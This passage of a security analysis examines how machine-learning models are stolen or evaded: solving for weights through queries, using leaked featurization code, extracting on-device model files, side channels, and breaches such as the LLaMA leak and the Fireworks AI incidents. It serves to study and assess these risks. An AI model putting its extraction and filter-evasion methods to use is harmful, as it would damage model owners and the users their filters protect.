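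Retraining can reproduce some simpler models almost exactly. A logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has a single best solution, and a good training program gets very close to it from any starting point. Someone with the Fraud Detection Handbook's payments, feature functions and settings could reproduce such a model's sixteen parameters without querying it.

### Solving for a model that reads text

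Featurization code shows an attacker which numbers the model receives. Tramèr and colleagues write a service as $f(\text{ex}(M))$, where $M$ is the raw input, $\text{ex}$ the feature extraction and $f$ the model. The three-query solution of a logistic regression worked because the attacker could choose the features directly, which isn't possible when the service accepts only raw text.

Suppose the same model now filters spam. Its features are the number of links in an email ($x_1$) and the number of times the recipient's name appears ($x_2$), with the same weights as before: $w_1=2$, $w_2=-0.5$ and $b=-1$. The attacker sends three emails:

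| Email | Links | Names | Probability of spam | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Report attached" | 0 | 0 | 0.269 | −1 |
| The same, with a link | 1 | 0 | 0.731 | 1 |
| The same, with the recipient's name | 0 | 1 | 0.182 | −1.5 |

The attacker can still convert the probabilities into weighted sums, but doesn't know which features produced them. The link raised the sum by 2, perhaps because the model counts links or because it checks whether there are any. Both explanations fit all three answers, but they predict different probabilities for an email with three links. If the model counts links, the sum is $2\times3-1=5$ and the probability is 0.993, whereas if it only checks for a link, the probability stays at 0.731. Similarly, the name might matter because it is the recipient's, because it has a capital letter or because it makes the email longer. The attacker also doesn't know how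 many features there are, so can't tell how many equations the attack needs.

With the featurization code, the attacker can compute $\text{ex}(M)$ for any email on their own computer. Each query then gives a complete equation again:

$$\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}=w\cdot\text{ex}(M_i)+b$$

The three emails have features $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, so the attacker recovers the weights exactly as before. In general, recovering a model with $d$ features takes $d+1$ emails whose features give independent equations. If no email can change one feature without also changing another, the attacker may be unable to separate their weights. The copy is still right on every possible email, because computing its output doesn't require knowing the weights separately.

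To steal the model, the attacker only needs to run the featurization code forwards, from email to features. To evade the filter, the attacker must also work backwards, from features that would pass to an email that has them. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) calls this the inverse mapping problem. For example, a malicious app might pass a detector if one of its features were zero, but removing that feature could stop the app from working.

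An attacker who doesn't know the features can also choose their own and train a surrogate on the model's answers. According to MITRE, researchers discovered that the security company Proofpoint's email filter left its scores in email headers. They sent many emails through the filter, collected the scores and built a copy, which they used to write emails that got past the real filter. Without the feature map they couldn't solve for the model exactly, but an inexact copy was enough to evade it.

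### What the interface reveals about the features

Sometimes an attacker can work out the feature map through queries. Amazon documented only part of its feature extraction, so Tramèr and colleagues guessed the rest and tried to extract the model using each guess. If the extracted model matched the target, the guess was probably right. They learned, for example, that Amazon used one-hot encoding, which turns a choice among three countries into three numbers, one of them 1 and the others 0.

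The attack also exploited how Amazon handled incomplete queries. If a customer left out a field, the service set all of that field's features to zero, so the attacker could fill in one field at a time and get equations that were easy to solve.

Numeric fields took more work because the attacker also had to find the edges of Amazon's bins, which the service had chosen so that each bin held an equal share of the training data. Finding one edge to within a thousandth of the field's range takes about ten queries, so a field with ten bins, and therefore nine edges, might take about 90. The smallest binned model in the experiments took 278 queries and cost three cents, and the copy matched it on every input tested. The edges also revealed facts about the private data, such as the value below which a tenth of the records fell.

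The featurization code might not have contained these edges. Code can define how to sort a number into bins, while a separate file stores the edges computed from the training data. A spam filter's vocabulary and the averages used to rescale a number are also computed from training data and can be stored separately. An attacker needs both the code and these stored values to reproduce the features.

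An attacker doesn't need to know every transformation to copy a model. Suppose a logistic regression subtracts 50 from a number, divides by 10 and multiplies by a weight of 2. The result, $2(x-50)/10$, equals $0.2x-10$. An attacker who doesn't know about the rescaling finds a weight of 0.2 and a constant lower by 10, and the copy gives the same answers.

How far this extends to text is uncertain. Tramèr and colleagues thought attackers could easily work out common text features, such as word counts, but did not test this. Jagielski and colleagues consider features harder to infer than labels, though their preliminary work suggested this was not a serious obstacle. The successful demonstrations on Amazon involved transformations applied to each field separately.

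Owners sometimes expose their featurization code by shipping it to customers. MITRE describes an attack on a detector made by Kaspersky, an antivirus company. The detector extracted features on the customer's computer and sent them to a model in the cloud. Researchers had only black-box access to the model, but by studying the local program they learned that the model used information from file headers, statistics about sections of the file and text strings. They used the product to label their own collection of files, trained a surrogate and altered malware to fool it. Most of the altered files also got past the real detector.

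For the fraud scorer, the code would be less useful because many features depend on stored payment history. Of the handbook model's 15 features, a fraud ring using its own cards could compute nine: the amount, the time markers and the six that describe the customer. The other six depend on other people's payments at the terminal.

The ring could partly get around this by using one busy terminal for a short time, so that those six features hardly change. Their combined contribution would then act as part of the constant, leaving nine weights and one constant to find with ten payments. The recovered weights and constant would predict scores only at that terminal and for a while. The attack would also require precise probabilities from a logistic regression, whereas Radar returns whole-number scores from a more complicated model.

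### Taking away one kind of knowledge at a time

*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) compared the value of different kinds of attacker knowledge by removing each one separately. Its FAIL framework describes an attacker by the features they know, the learning algorithm they use, the training instances they have and the features they can change (their leverage). An exposed file can improve the first three, but it doesn't necessarily increase the attacker's leverage.

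They tested evasion and poisoning attacks. In the evasion test, the attacker altered pictures of handwritten digits to fool a surrogate and then tried them on the target. In the poisoning tests, the attacker planned how to tamper with the target's training data so that it would misclassify one chosen input. The poisoning targets were a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs and a detector of malicious Android apps, which used 545,333 features and was trained on about 85,000 apps. The attacker could not query the targets to improve the attacks.

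| What the attacker lacked | Evasion, digits | Poisoning, photographs | Poisoning, malware detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 70% | 50% |
| Some features | 3–7% | 63–71% | 3–12% |
| The exact algorithm or its settings | 10–20% | 65–67% | 33–35% |
| Part of the training set | 18% | 68% | 27% |

The malware detector gives the clearest evidence for keeping features secret, because missing features hindered the attacker more than missing data did. An attacker who knew 60% of the features succeeded 12% of the time, while one who knew every feature but had only a tenth of the training set succeeded 27% of the time. An attacker who had none of the original training apps and used about 8,500 others of the same kind succeeded 21% of the time.

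Not knowing all the features also made the attacker overconfident. The poisoning attacks appeared to work 77% to 79% of the time on the surrogate, which used only the known features. An attacker who relied on that estimate would have launched many attacks that failed.

The image results are less clear. Suciu and colleagues hid features by cropping the edges of the pictures, which hardly affected poisoning, perhaps because the middle of a photograph usually contains most of what matters. Evasion success on digit images fell sharply whatever the attacker lacked, so features were not uniquely important there. All these figures measure success at evasion or poisoning, so they are only indirect evidence of how accurate or faithful a stolen model would be.

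Later tests partly support these findings. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023) examined image attacks in which the surrogate and target models differed in data source, architecture or class balance. It found that the attacks often transferred poorly, and that they could be less effective when attackers created their own surrogate data.

McFadden and colleagues had much more success against Android malware detectors. Their attack uses a surrogate to learn which changes to try and when to query the target, which returns only "malicious" or "benign". It succeeded 78.8% of the time on average across seven detectors and three sets of features, even though the surrogates were trained on different data from the targets. However, the three sets overlap, since one is a subset of another and the third is an extension of it. Their attacker could also learn from the target's responses, unlike the attackers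 in the FAIL tests. Hiding features therefore seems to protect a service less when attackers can keep querying it and already know roughly what it measures.

### The Yandex leak

In January 2023, someone published about 45 gigabytes of source code from the Russian search company Yandex. Yandex said that nobody had hacked it and that the code differed from the version in use. Search specialists who went through the files found a list of 1,922 ranking factors, the features used to order search results. The factors included links between pages, the age of a page and user behaviour, and many were labelled as no longer in use.

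The leak included weights for some simple formulas but few trained models, and it did not include the full data behind the rankings. The list of factors could save a rival search company years of experimentation by showing what Yandex had found worth measuring. To compute the factors, however, the rival would need its own index of the web and, for those based on user behaviour, records of what people clicked.

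Website owners who want to rank higher are in a position like the fraud ring's. They learned which properties of a page might matter, but usually not how much each one counted. Search results reveal little about this because they show an order and no scores. Even if the ranking were a simple weighted sum, finding page $A$ above page $B$ would only tell an observer that

$$w\cdot\big(\text{ex}(A)-\text{ex}(B)\big)>0$$

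A ranked list of ten results gives nine such inequalities, which many different sets of weights would satisfy. Also, Yandex's main ranking models were large collections of decision trees, which are much harder to reconstruct than a weighted sum.

An attacker who knows which factors a model uses can't necessarily change them. A website's owner can rewrite a page in an afternoon but can't make it older. When Suciu and colleagues attacked a model that predicts which organisations will suffer a data breach, the attack worked 63% of the time in one scenario, but only 5% of the time when the attacker could influence fewer features.

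Yandex's code was therefore less useful to an attacker than the spam filter's would be. The spam filter computes its features from the email alone, so anyone with the code can compute them too. An outsider with Yandex's code is probably closest to the attacker in the FAIL tests who lacks some of the features, since the outsider may know a factor's name without being able to find its value.

### Training recipes for the most capable models

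The recipe for training a large language model is also valuable. It includes the architecture, the mixture of training text and how to filter it, and the order and settings of the training stages. Much of this is in the training code, and the rest is in internal documents and employees' memories.

A good description of how a model was built can be enough to build a similar one without access to the original. In 2019, OpenAI delayed the release of the largest version of GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. Before the release, outside researchers built their own version from public documentation. According to *Case Studies Page*, they collected text like OpenAI's, adapted the code of a public model called Grover to use GPT-2's training objective, and started with Grover's settings. The page classifies this as replication rather than extraction and notes that replicas generally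 have lower fidelity.

OpenAI had published that recipe, but leading developers now keep much of theirs secret. A secret recipe could be very valuable to a rival, because better methods make it possible to train an equally capable model with less computing power.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $50 million with the latest recipe would cost $300 million with one from a year earlier. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models lag by seven months on average. A developer whose methods were that far behind could cut its training costs by a factor of roughly $6^{7/12}$, or nearly three, by using the latest recipe.

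This calculation assumes that a rival lags only because its methods are worse, and that it could use a stolen recipe immediately. But the code may depend on the owner's hardware, software and data. The advantage would also shrink as the rival's own methods improved, and a recipe is of little use to someone who can't afford to run it.

A recipe could still help with reinforcement learning, for which distilled answers are of little direct use. The code for that stage, its tasks and the programs that check the results would let a rival run the process on its own model.

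## What possession of the model file gives an attacker

An attacker who takes the finished model file needs neither the recipe nor the training data, because the owner has already done the training. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a survey of the security of AI models that run on phones, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe a typical file as holding the weights, the network's structure, its operations, the form of its inputs and outputs, and extras such as labels or a vocabulary. The weights are of little use without the structure. The spam filter in the earlier example has weights of 2 and −0.5 and a constant of −1, but those three numbers alone could describe six different filters, depending on which number goes where.

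An attacker with the complete file has $\hat\theta = \theta$, so $\hat f(x) = f(x)$ for every input, including those the target gets wrong. The copy meets all four standards of success without any queries or training. When Jagielski and colleagues retrained a model on the owner's data, they got only about 93% fidelity, because tiny rounding differences grow during training. These differences grow little in a single prediction, so running the file on another chip may change the last digits of a score but rarely changes the answer.

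Converting a file to run in different software can introduce larger differences. Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, converted 155 of Apple's compiled models to run in ordinary desktop software, but assumed without checking that the results would match the phone's.

### Gradients, private tests and fine-tuning

The file also lets an attacker calculate gradients, which show how much the model's score changes as each input number changes. Attackers with only black-box access have to estimate these slopes from many queries, while one calculation from the weights gives them all. If $g_i$ is the slope for input number $i$ and the attacker changes that number by a small amount $\delta_i$, then

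$$\text{change in score} \approx \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

Suppose an image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, every slope is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker can change each number by 0.03 without anyone noticing. If the attacker gives every change the same sign as its slope, the score rises by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.92. If the attacker picks the signs at random, their effects mostly cancel out and the score typically moves by about 0.017, 55 times less.

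TensorFlow Lite, a common format for models on phones, does not support calculating gradients, which an attacker can use to plan evasion. Conversion tools rebuild these models in a form that does, according to Huang and colleagues. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review, describes one such tool that converted 92.6% of 244 real TensorFlow Lite models.

An attacker can also test a copy as often as they like without the owner seeing. Agyemang and colleagues ran more than 77,000 altered inputs through copies of Apple's models. One of these models sorts text messages in Indian English into promotional and transactional. It classified all 20 test messages correctly, but inserting invisible characters between the letters changed its answer on 13 of them. The attack required a copy to test on but no gradients. Twenty messages are too few to estimate how often the attack would work in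 general.

Fine-tuning lets the attacker adapt the copy to a new purpose, including one the owner would refuse to serve. For example, a rival payment company could fine-tune a stolen fraud model on its own customers' payments. The result would no longer match the target exactly, but the rival would presumably prefer a model that suits its own customers.

### What the file may lack

A complete model file may not be enough to run the service. Sun, Sun and colleagues (*Mind Your Weight(s)*, 2020) examined an Android app whose malware detector was readable, but the developer had encrypted the description of its more than one thousand features. They recovered the description from the running app and could then use the model. To use a fraud scorer, an attacker would also need the stored payment history.

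Language models need a tokenizer, the program that splits text into the tokens they read. Apple's message filter for US English takes a grid of numbers as input. In the files they recovered, Agyemang and colleagues could not find the software that converts a message into this grid, so they invented their own conversion. As a result, they had the real weights but could only approximate how the filter would treat a given message.

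How often this prevents reuse depends on the kind of model. Sun and colleagues found that more than 81% of the apps in their study contained models that could be used directly, typically ones that take ordinary images or video. *NeuroDeX* (2025) cites a similar figure, 82.73%, for DeMistify, a tool that extracts models from apps and reuses the services around them.

The software that runs a model is often easy to get. Google publishes the code of LiteRT-LM, which runs its small language model Gemini Nano in Chrome, according to Google's *On-device GenAI in Chrome, Chromebook Plus, and Pixel Watch with LiteRT-LM*. Hardware is a bigger obstacle for large models. At two bytes per weight, a model with 65 billion weights needs 130 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary laptop has.

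A copied file also misses later improvements. Google's *Model management in Chrome* says that the company updates Gemini Nano regularly and that Chrome checks for new versions when it starts. A stolen copy of a fraud model would go out of date as the owner updated the original.

### When the attacker has only part of the weights

The value of a partial copy depends on which part it is. The last layer of LLaMA 7B, with 2% of the weights, is of little use by itself, but an even smaller part of another model might contain everything its owner wanted to keep secret. Google's documentation describes LoRA weights, a small add-on that specialises a general model for a task such as proofreading. The add-on changes a weight matrix $W$ to

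$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million weights. If $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, together they hold only 131,072, less than 1% as many. When a company has specialised a public model in this way, an attacker can download $W$ and needs to steal only $B$ and $A$ for an exact copy. If $W$ is secret, the add-on is nearly useless.

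Which layers are missing also matters. Suppose an attacker has everything except the last layer, which turns a list $h$ of 512 numbers into scores by computing $Wh+c$. The attacker can calculate $h$ for any input, so if the service returns raw scores, each query gives one linear equation for each row of $W$. With 513 queries whose equations are independent, the attacker can solve for the whole layer, just as Tramèr and colleagues solved for a logistic regression. An attacker without the first layer cannot calculate the output of any later layer and would have to train a replacement.

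Some owners release weights in an altered form meant to hide the originals. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (2025) broke one such scheme, TaylorMLP, which disguises the MLP layers, a large part of a language model. For Llama-2-13B, which has 13 billion weights, the attack recovered most of the weights to within 1% in less than ten minutes, on a computer with 20 processor cores and no graphics chip. Another attack, ArrowMatch, recovers disguised weights by comparing them with the public model the owner started from, according to Huang and colleagues' survey.

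A thief may also take a less precise copy because it is smaller, and the lost precision matters little to someone who only wants a capable model. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, compressed language models to between a sixteenth and a hundredth of their size with little loss of quality. That would shrink a one-terabyte file to between 10 and 63 gigabytes, and cut a 100-day transfer to between one and about six days.

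Side channels are physical traces of a computation, such as its timing, power use or memory traffic, from which an attacker can infer parts of a model. Timing usually reveals only coarse properties such as the model's size or architecture, according to *CloakLM* (2026). *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes attacks that recover weights from memory access patterns, power use or electromagnetic emissions. Progress is slow, though, and *Guess My Weight* (2026) presents a method for recovering a single weight from power measurements. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues simulated noise-free measurements and needed 5,000 to make a working copy of a network with eight layers, while 200,000 were not enough for one with 21. With realistic noise, even the first layer took more than ten million measurements. The attacker has to reconstruct the model from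 many observations, as with queries, but also needs access to the machine that runs it, as with file theft. In *SoK* (2024), a review of attacks on models in phones and other devices, Nayan, Guo and colleagues doubt that side-channel attacks are practical, since the attacker must share hardware or memory with the model and record a lot of data unnoticed.

### Files that every user receives

A phone can run a model without an internet connection only if the model file is on the phone. Developers who offer offline use therefore give the file to every user, including any who want to steal it.

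Sun and colleagues did the first large study of how well developers protect these files. They collected 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores and found 1,468 with models on board. To find out which models were encrypted, they measured how random each file looked. If $p_i$ is the share of a file's bytes that have the value $i$, its entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{i=0}^{255} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

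A file's entropy can be at most 8 bits per byte. Encrypted files nearly reach that, while ordinary model files mostly fell between 3.5 and 7.5. Sun and colleagues set the threshold at 7.99 and excluded compressed files, which also look random. By this test, 602 of the apps, or 41%, did not protect their models at all. Anyone could download one of these apps and unpack it to get the model.

Encrypted models were harder to get, but an app has to decrypt its model before using it. Sun and colleagues ran apps on their own phones and looked for the decrypted model in memory. They tried 82 apps and got the machine-learning feature to run in 29. Many of the failures were unrelated to encryption; some apps, for example, required a local phone number or bank account. They recovered models from 18 of the 29 apps, or 62% (the paper prints 66%), and 22% of all the apps they tried. Developers often buy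 the same models from the same suppliers, so these 18 models affected 347 apps.

Sun and colleagues estimated that a thief could save $772,040 in development costs, based on an imaginary project using a public collection of face photographs:

| Cost | Basis | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 750,000 images at $0.012 each | $9,000 |
| Salaries | Five engineers for a year at $145,000 each | $725,000 |
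| Storage and computing | 305 gigabytes and one rented machine for a year | $38,040 |

Salaries make up 94% of the total, so it depends almost entirely on the assumption that five engineers would need a year. The total is also not the cost of any model they recovered. As with the labels that Shafran and colleagues priced, the saving depends on what the thief could have bought legally. Face++, a Chinese supplier of face-recognition software, charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for offline use. A thief who could buy that licence would save much less per year, since $772,040 would pay for about four to fifteen years of it.

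### Has protection improved?

In *THEMIS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched 63,121 apps on Google Play and found 403 that contained TensorFlow Lite models. Agyemang and colleagues examined model files from Apple's phones, tablets, computers and television boxes. Most of the files came from 2025 or 2026 versions of Apple's software.

| Files examined | Number | Readable without decryption | Encrypted models recovered |
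|---|---|---|---|
| Android apps, 2020 | 6,522 | 4,254 (65%) | 18 of 29 that ran |
| Google Play apps, 2025 | 1,366 | 1,345 (98%) | 19 of 21 |
| Apple devices, 2026 | 1,137 | At least 368 (32%) | None found |

In 2020, developers had protected 23% of the different models on Google Play, compared with 1.5% of those in the 2025 study. The two Android studies are not directly comparable, because the later one covered only one format and only app categories related to image tasks. It also looked for standard file names, so it may have missed encrypted models with unusual names. When Sun and colleagues checked 100 apps by hand, 24 followed no clear naming convention.

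Recovery has improved, though. On the same 21 encrypted models, the 2020 method recovered seven and the THEMIS tool recovered 19. The older method often produced files without a description of their inputs and outputs, which THEMIS could fill in by observing how the app used the model. In their survey, Huang and colleagues still consider theft far from easy when developers use their own encryption or unusual software.

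The 32% for Apple is a minimum because the automatic scan by Agyemang and colleagues could confirm readable weights in only some files. They had to read others with specialised programs. Apple did not necessarily encrypt the rest, since they found no encryption in any format they could recognise. Of the 855 compiled models they tried to run, 155 worked after conversion and another 566 worked in Apple's own software.

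Google's Chrome browser similarly downloads Gemini Nano to desktop computers by default, as a file of several gigabytes, according to Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026). One user had already copied an earlier version and published it on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The page, *gemini nano extracted from chrome*, lists two fine-tuned versions. Another user converted a June 2024 version to a standard format, which took just over seven hours on a computer with 32 gigabytes of memory, according to Hugging Face's *Gemini Nano Safetensors*.

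None of this suggests that protection has improved since 2020. Some owners may not think protection is worth the effort. Most models in the THEMIS study were smaller than 30 megabytes, and a company that wants to keep a more valuable model secret can leave it on its own servers. Sun and colleagues found 1,341 apps that used remote models from Google, Amazon or Baidu, almost as many as they found with models on the phone.

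### The LLaMA leak

A file can also leak when it is shared with only a few selected people. On February 24, 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA language models, which had between 7 and 65 billion weights, to researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. CyberScoop reports that Meta planned to approve applications case by case. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan.

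The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also send pieces of it to others. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face too, and that Meta sent takedown requests. Someone proposed adding the BitTorrent link to Meta's own GitHub page. According to Boughedda, Meta told Vice that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process". Meta's statement does not make clear whether an approved researcher passed the files on or someone obtained them without approval.

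Takedown requests could remove copies of LLaMA from public websites, but not from the computers of people who had already downloaded them and could share them again. Meta's licence still gave companies a legal reason not to use the models commercially, but it could not stop a copy from working. An owner who catches someone extracting a model through queries can close the account to prevent further queries. Meta could not cut off people who had the LLaMA files this way, because the models ran without any contact with the company.

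## How pipeline artifacts come to be exposed, and how often

Meta distributed LLaMA deliberately, and a phone app that works offline has to include its model. Most other owners never intend outsiders to see their data, code or model files. The documented causes of unintended exposure are open storage, credentials left in code, overly broad internal access, vendors and insiders. A credential is a password, key or token that lets a person or program into a system; security companies also call it a secret. Many incidents have more than one cause, because a credential from one place often gives access to another.

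### Open storage and leaked keys

In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It contained more than a million lines of logs, including some access keys and users' chats with DeepSeek's models. The chats included the models' outputs, the kind of data needed to distill a model. DeepSeek closed the database soon after Wiz reported it. Wiz's technology chief told Reuters that others had probably found it too because it was so easy to find, but there is no public sign that anyone trained a model on the logs. A thief would have had little reason to, since DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model that month.

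Microsoft's AI researchers exposed 38 terabytes of private files through a link they had shared for downloading some published image-recognition models, Wiz reported in September 2023. The link gave access to the whole storage account, including backups of two employees' computers that contained passwords, keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. It had worked for almost three years. The models were meant to be public, so the exposure gave a model thief nothing directly, but the passwords might have opened other systems. Microsoft said that no customer data was exposed, and no copied model has been traced to the link.

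Programmers leave keys in code because a program often needs one to reach its data, and typing it into the code is the quickest way to make the program work. If they later publish the code, they publish the key too. Deleting the line doesn't help much, because code-sharing sites keep earlier versions. In a November 2025 survey of leading AI companies, Wiz described an unnamed company whose Hugging Face key remained in a deleted copy of some code. The key gave access to about a thousand private models. The same company had also leaked keys to a service that records training runs, which exposed training data. Of the cases here, this one is closest to the simplest form of the claim, because anyone could have found the key to the model files. Wiz reported no evidence that anyone else had used the key.

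### Colleagues and employees

When internal accounts can open more files than their users need, someone who steals one login can reach many files. Microsoft's red team had only an ordinary login when it found the Azure training data, and it is the only group in these cases known to have built a copy of the model from what it reached.

Real intruders have also got into internal systems. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that someone had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology from an employee forum. The intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Design discussions are closest to a training recipe, so they might save a rival some experiments, but nobody could run them as a model. The Times did not report that anyone had used them to build anything.

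An insider can take files without breaking in. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account over about a year from May 2022. He was also secretly working with two Chinese technology companies, one of which he had founded. Google didn't find the uploads until December 2023. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft.

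The documents described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together as one machine. They contained no model weights or training data. Someone with Google's designs could in principle build a better computer for training models, but would still need the chips, the data and a training recipe. Prosecutors said Ding told investors he could build such a computer by copying Google's technology. There is no public sign that he finished one. His conviction is good evidence that a trusted employee can take a great deal and go unnoticed for over a year, but it does little to show that such theft produces a working copy of a model.

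### Vendors

An AI company may pay one vendor for training data, another to test its models and a third to run them. Each vendor holds some of the company's artifacts or the credentials to access them, and a break-in at one vendor can affect all of that vendor's customers. Mercor, a training-data startup valued at $10 billion, confirmed such a breach in 2026. According to intelligibberish's *AI Security Roundup* (2026), an attack through LiteLLM, an open-source tool for sending requests to different language models, exposed data that Mercor was collecting for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

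If that data included tasks and worked solutions by human experts, it would be expensive to replace. The breach also made material for three competitors accessible to one intruder. There are no public reports of anyone training a model on it.

Braintrust, a startup that helps companies evaluate their AI systems, told all its customers in early May 2026 to replace the keys they had stored with it. Secure Blink's *Braintrust confirms AWS cloud breach* (2026) reports that someone had gained access to a cloud account containing customers' keys for AI models. Such a key lets its holder query a model at the customer's expense. It gives only black-box access, so a thief who wanted a copy of the model would still have to extract it through queries.

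An intruder accessed a limited set of Hugging Face's internal datasets and several of its credentials in July 2026, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

### The Fireworks AI breaches

Fireworks AI runs open models for more than 10,000 business customers and also lets them train their own versions. In October 2026, it suffered two break-ins, which are the best-documented recent case of a vendor exposing several kinds of pipeline artifact. David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, a security engineer's comparison of the companies' notices, provides most of these dates:

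| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| October 6 | Fireworks finds that someone is misusing its internal credentials |
| October 7 | Someone uses compromised credentials to read data belonging to Uber |
| October 9 | Fireworks publishes its first notice; Uber cuts its data connections |
| October 24 | An intruder reaches Fireworks' development machines through a cloud provider |
| October 29 | A tampered program appears on a marketplace run by Cursor |
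| November 2 | Fireworks tells Notion that some of its data is affected |
| November 9 | Fireworks publishes a much broader notice |

In the first notice, Fireworks reported that the intruder had reached the settings of evaluation jobs, which are test runs of a model, in a limited number of customer accounts. Customers had stored keys and tokens in those settings. At that point, Fireworks had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, training data or live requests.

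The November notice followed an investigation with Unit 42, a team at the security company Palo Alto Networks. Fireworks now said that the intruder had also reached account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights. It also disclosed the second break-in, in which the intruder ran an unauthorised program on development machines and reached more customer data. A person familiar with the matter said that breach involved tens of thousands of files, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

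It isn't clear which break-in exposed which artifacts. Bloomberg's reporters linked the datasets and incomplete models to the first break-in. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) mentions datasets after describing the second. Fireworks has not said how the intruder first obtained its internal credentials.

How useful the "incomplete" weights would be to a thief depends on what "incomplete" means. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, a report by 杨 (2026) for the Chinese outlet DoNews, describes them as unfinished. If they were saved partway through training, the file may hold every layer and work as a slightly worse model. If parts of the file were missing, its value would depend on which parts. Fireworks' customers build on open models, so the only secret part of some customers' models might have been a small LoRA add-on.

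#### What the intruder reached at Cursor, Notion and Uber

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had given Fireworks a key to a storage folder for sharing data. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, from November 13, says an attacker obtained the key and copied data from the folder. The folder held a limited number of coding-agent traces, mostly from 2025, that users had allowed Cursor to use for training. A trace records how an AI agent worked through a programming task. It would typically include the request, the files the agent read, the commands it ran and the code it wrote.

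These traces resemble what distillers pay to collect, since they show coding work step by step, but the exposed collection was probably small by comparison. Cursor says it included traces from fewer than 0.05% of users, or fewer than 500 in every million. If 500 people each had 100 traces of 25,000 tokens, the collection would hold 1.25 billion tokens, worth about $19,000 at $15 per million. That is about a fiftieth of the 64 billion tokens in the smallest illustrative bill for distilling Claude. This estimate is generous, because much of a trace is text that the agent read rather than wrote. The traces were also mostly a year old, and distillers switch quickly to new models.

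Some of the traces contained credentials that Cursor had failed to remove, and the attacker used these to get into other business tools that Cursor used. From there, the attacker reached archived source code that was no longer in use, customer-support messages and summaries of some conversations with coding agents. Another stolen credential let the attacker put a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension on Cursor's marketplace, where up to 5,000 users may have received it. Cursor says that the attacker never reached its production systems or the code it ships.

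Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, had used Fireworks to classify conversations with its AI assistant. Like Fireworks' own notices, Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) shows the scope of the breach widening. On November 2, Fireworks reported that an intruder had reached a small set of data, which Notion found to be artificial test data. By November 8, the affected data included real chat transcripts. Fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces were affected. Most of the transcripts did not identify the writer or workspace. None contained the results of tools the assistant had used, so they are less useful than Cursor's traces for training an agent.

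The transcripts were exposed even though Fireworks keeps no record of live requests by default, as 杨's report explains. The default presumably did not apply because these conversations were a stored dataset. An owner who asks only whether a vendor keeps queries could therefore miss data the owner uploaded for another purpose.

At Uber, the attacker used the vendor's valid credentials to read driver's licence data in a cloud environment that Uber had built for the vendor. Uber's alerts did not go off. The data is personal information and not obviously part of a model, so the incident adds little evidence of model theft. David notes that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused the incidents at all three companies.

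#### Why the intruder wanted keys

Fireworks links the attack to a criminal group that sells stolen access to language models, a trade known as LLMjacking. The owner of the stolen key is billed for the queries the group's customers send. Greig reports that Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, had seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day and up to $1 million in total at some organisations.

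At $15 per million tokens, a million dollars buys about 67 billion tokens, slightly more than the 64 billion in the distillation example. Someone with stolen keys could therefore run a sizeable distillation project, and Anthropic alleges that some distillers used stolen keys. An intruder of this kind has access to a company's systems but still wants its models' answers more than its files, though a criminal group that resells access has different needs from a rival developer. No company affected by the Fireworks breaches has reported that anyone copied a model from the exposed weights, datasets or traces.

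### How common exposure is

Wiz's 2025 survey has the most relevant sample, the Forbes AI 50, which is the magazine's annual list of promising private AI companies. Wiz found that 65% had leaked secrets on GitHub, where programmers share code, and verified that the secrets were real. Since 65% of 50 is 32.5, Wiz either rounded the figure or counted only some of the companies.

Wiz searched more thoroughly than most surveys do. It included old versions of code, deleted copies and the personal accounts of employees, so 65% measures what had accumulated over years. A casual search of each company's current public code would presumably find less. The figure also includes secrets of every kind, and many keys open nothing related to a model. Let $k$ be the share of companies with a leaked working key and $m$ the share of those whose key opens a useful artifact. Then the share of companies with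 an artifact exposed in this way is

$$k \times m$$

With $k = 0.65$ and an invented value of $m = 0.05$, the estimated share is about 3%. Wiz's unnamed company is one known case among at most 50 companies, so the true share in this sample was at least 2%. It could be much higher, because Wiz published details of only a few companies.

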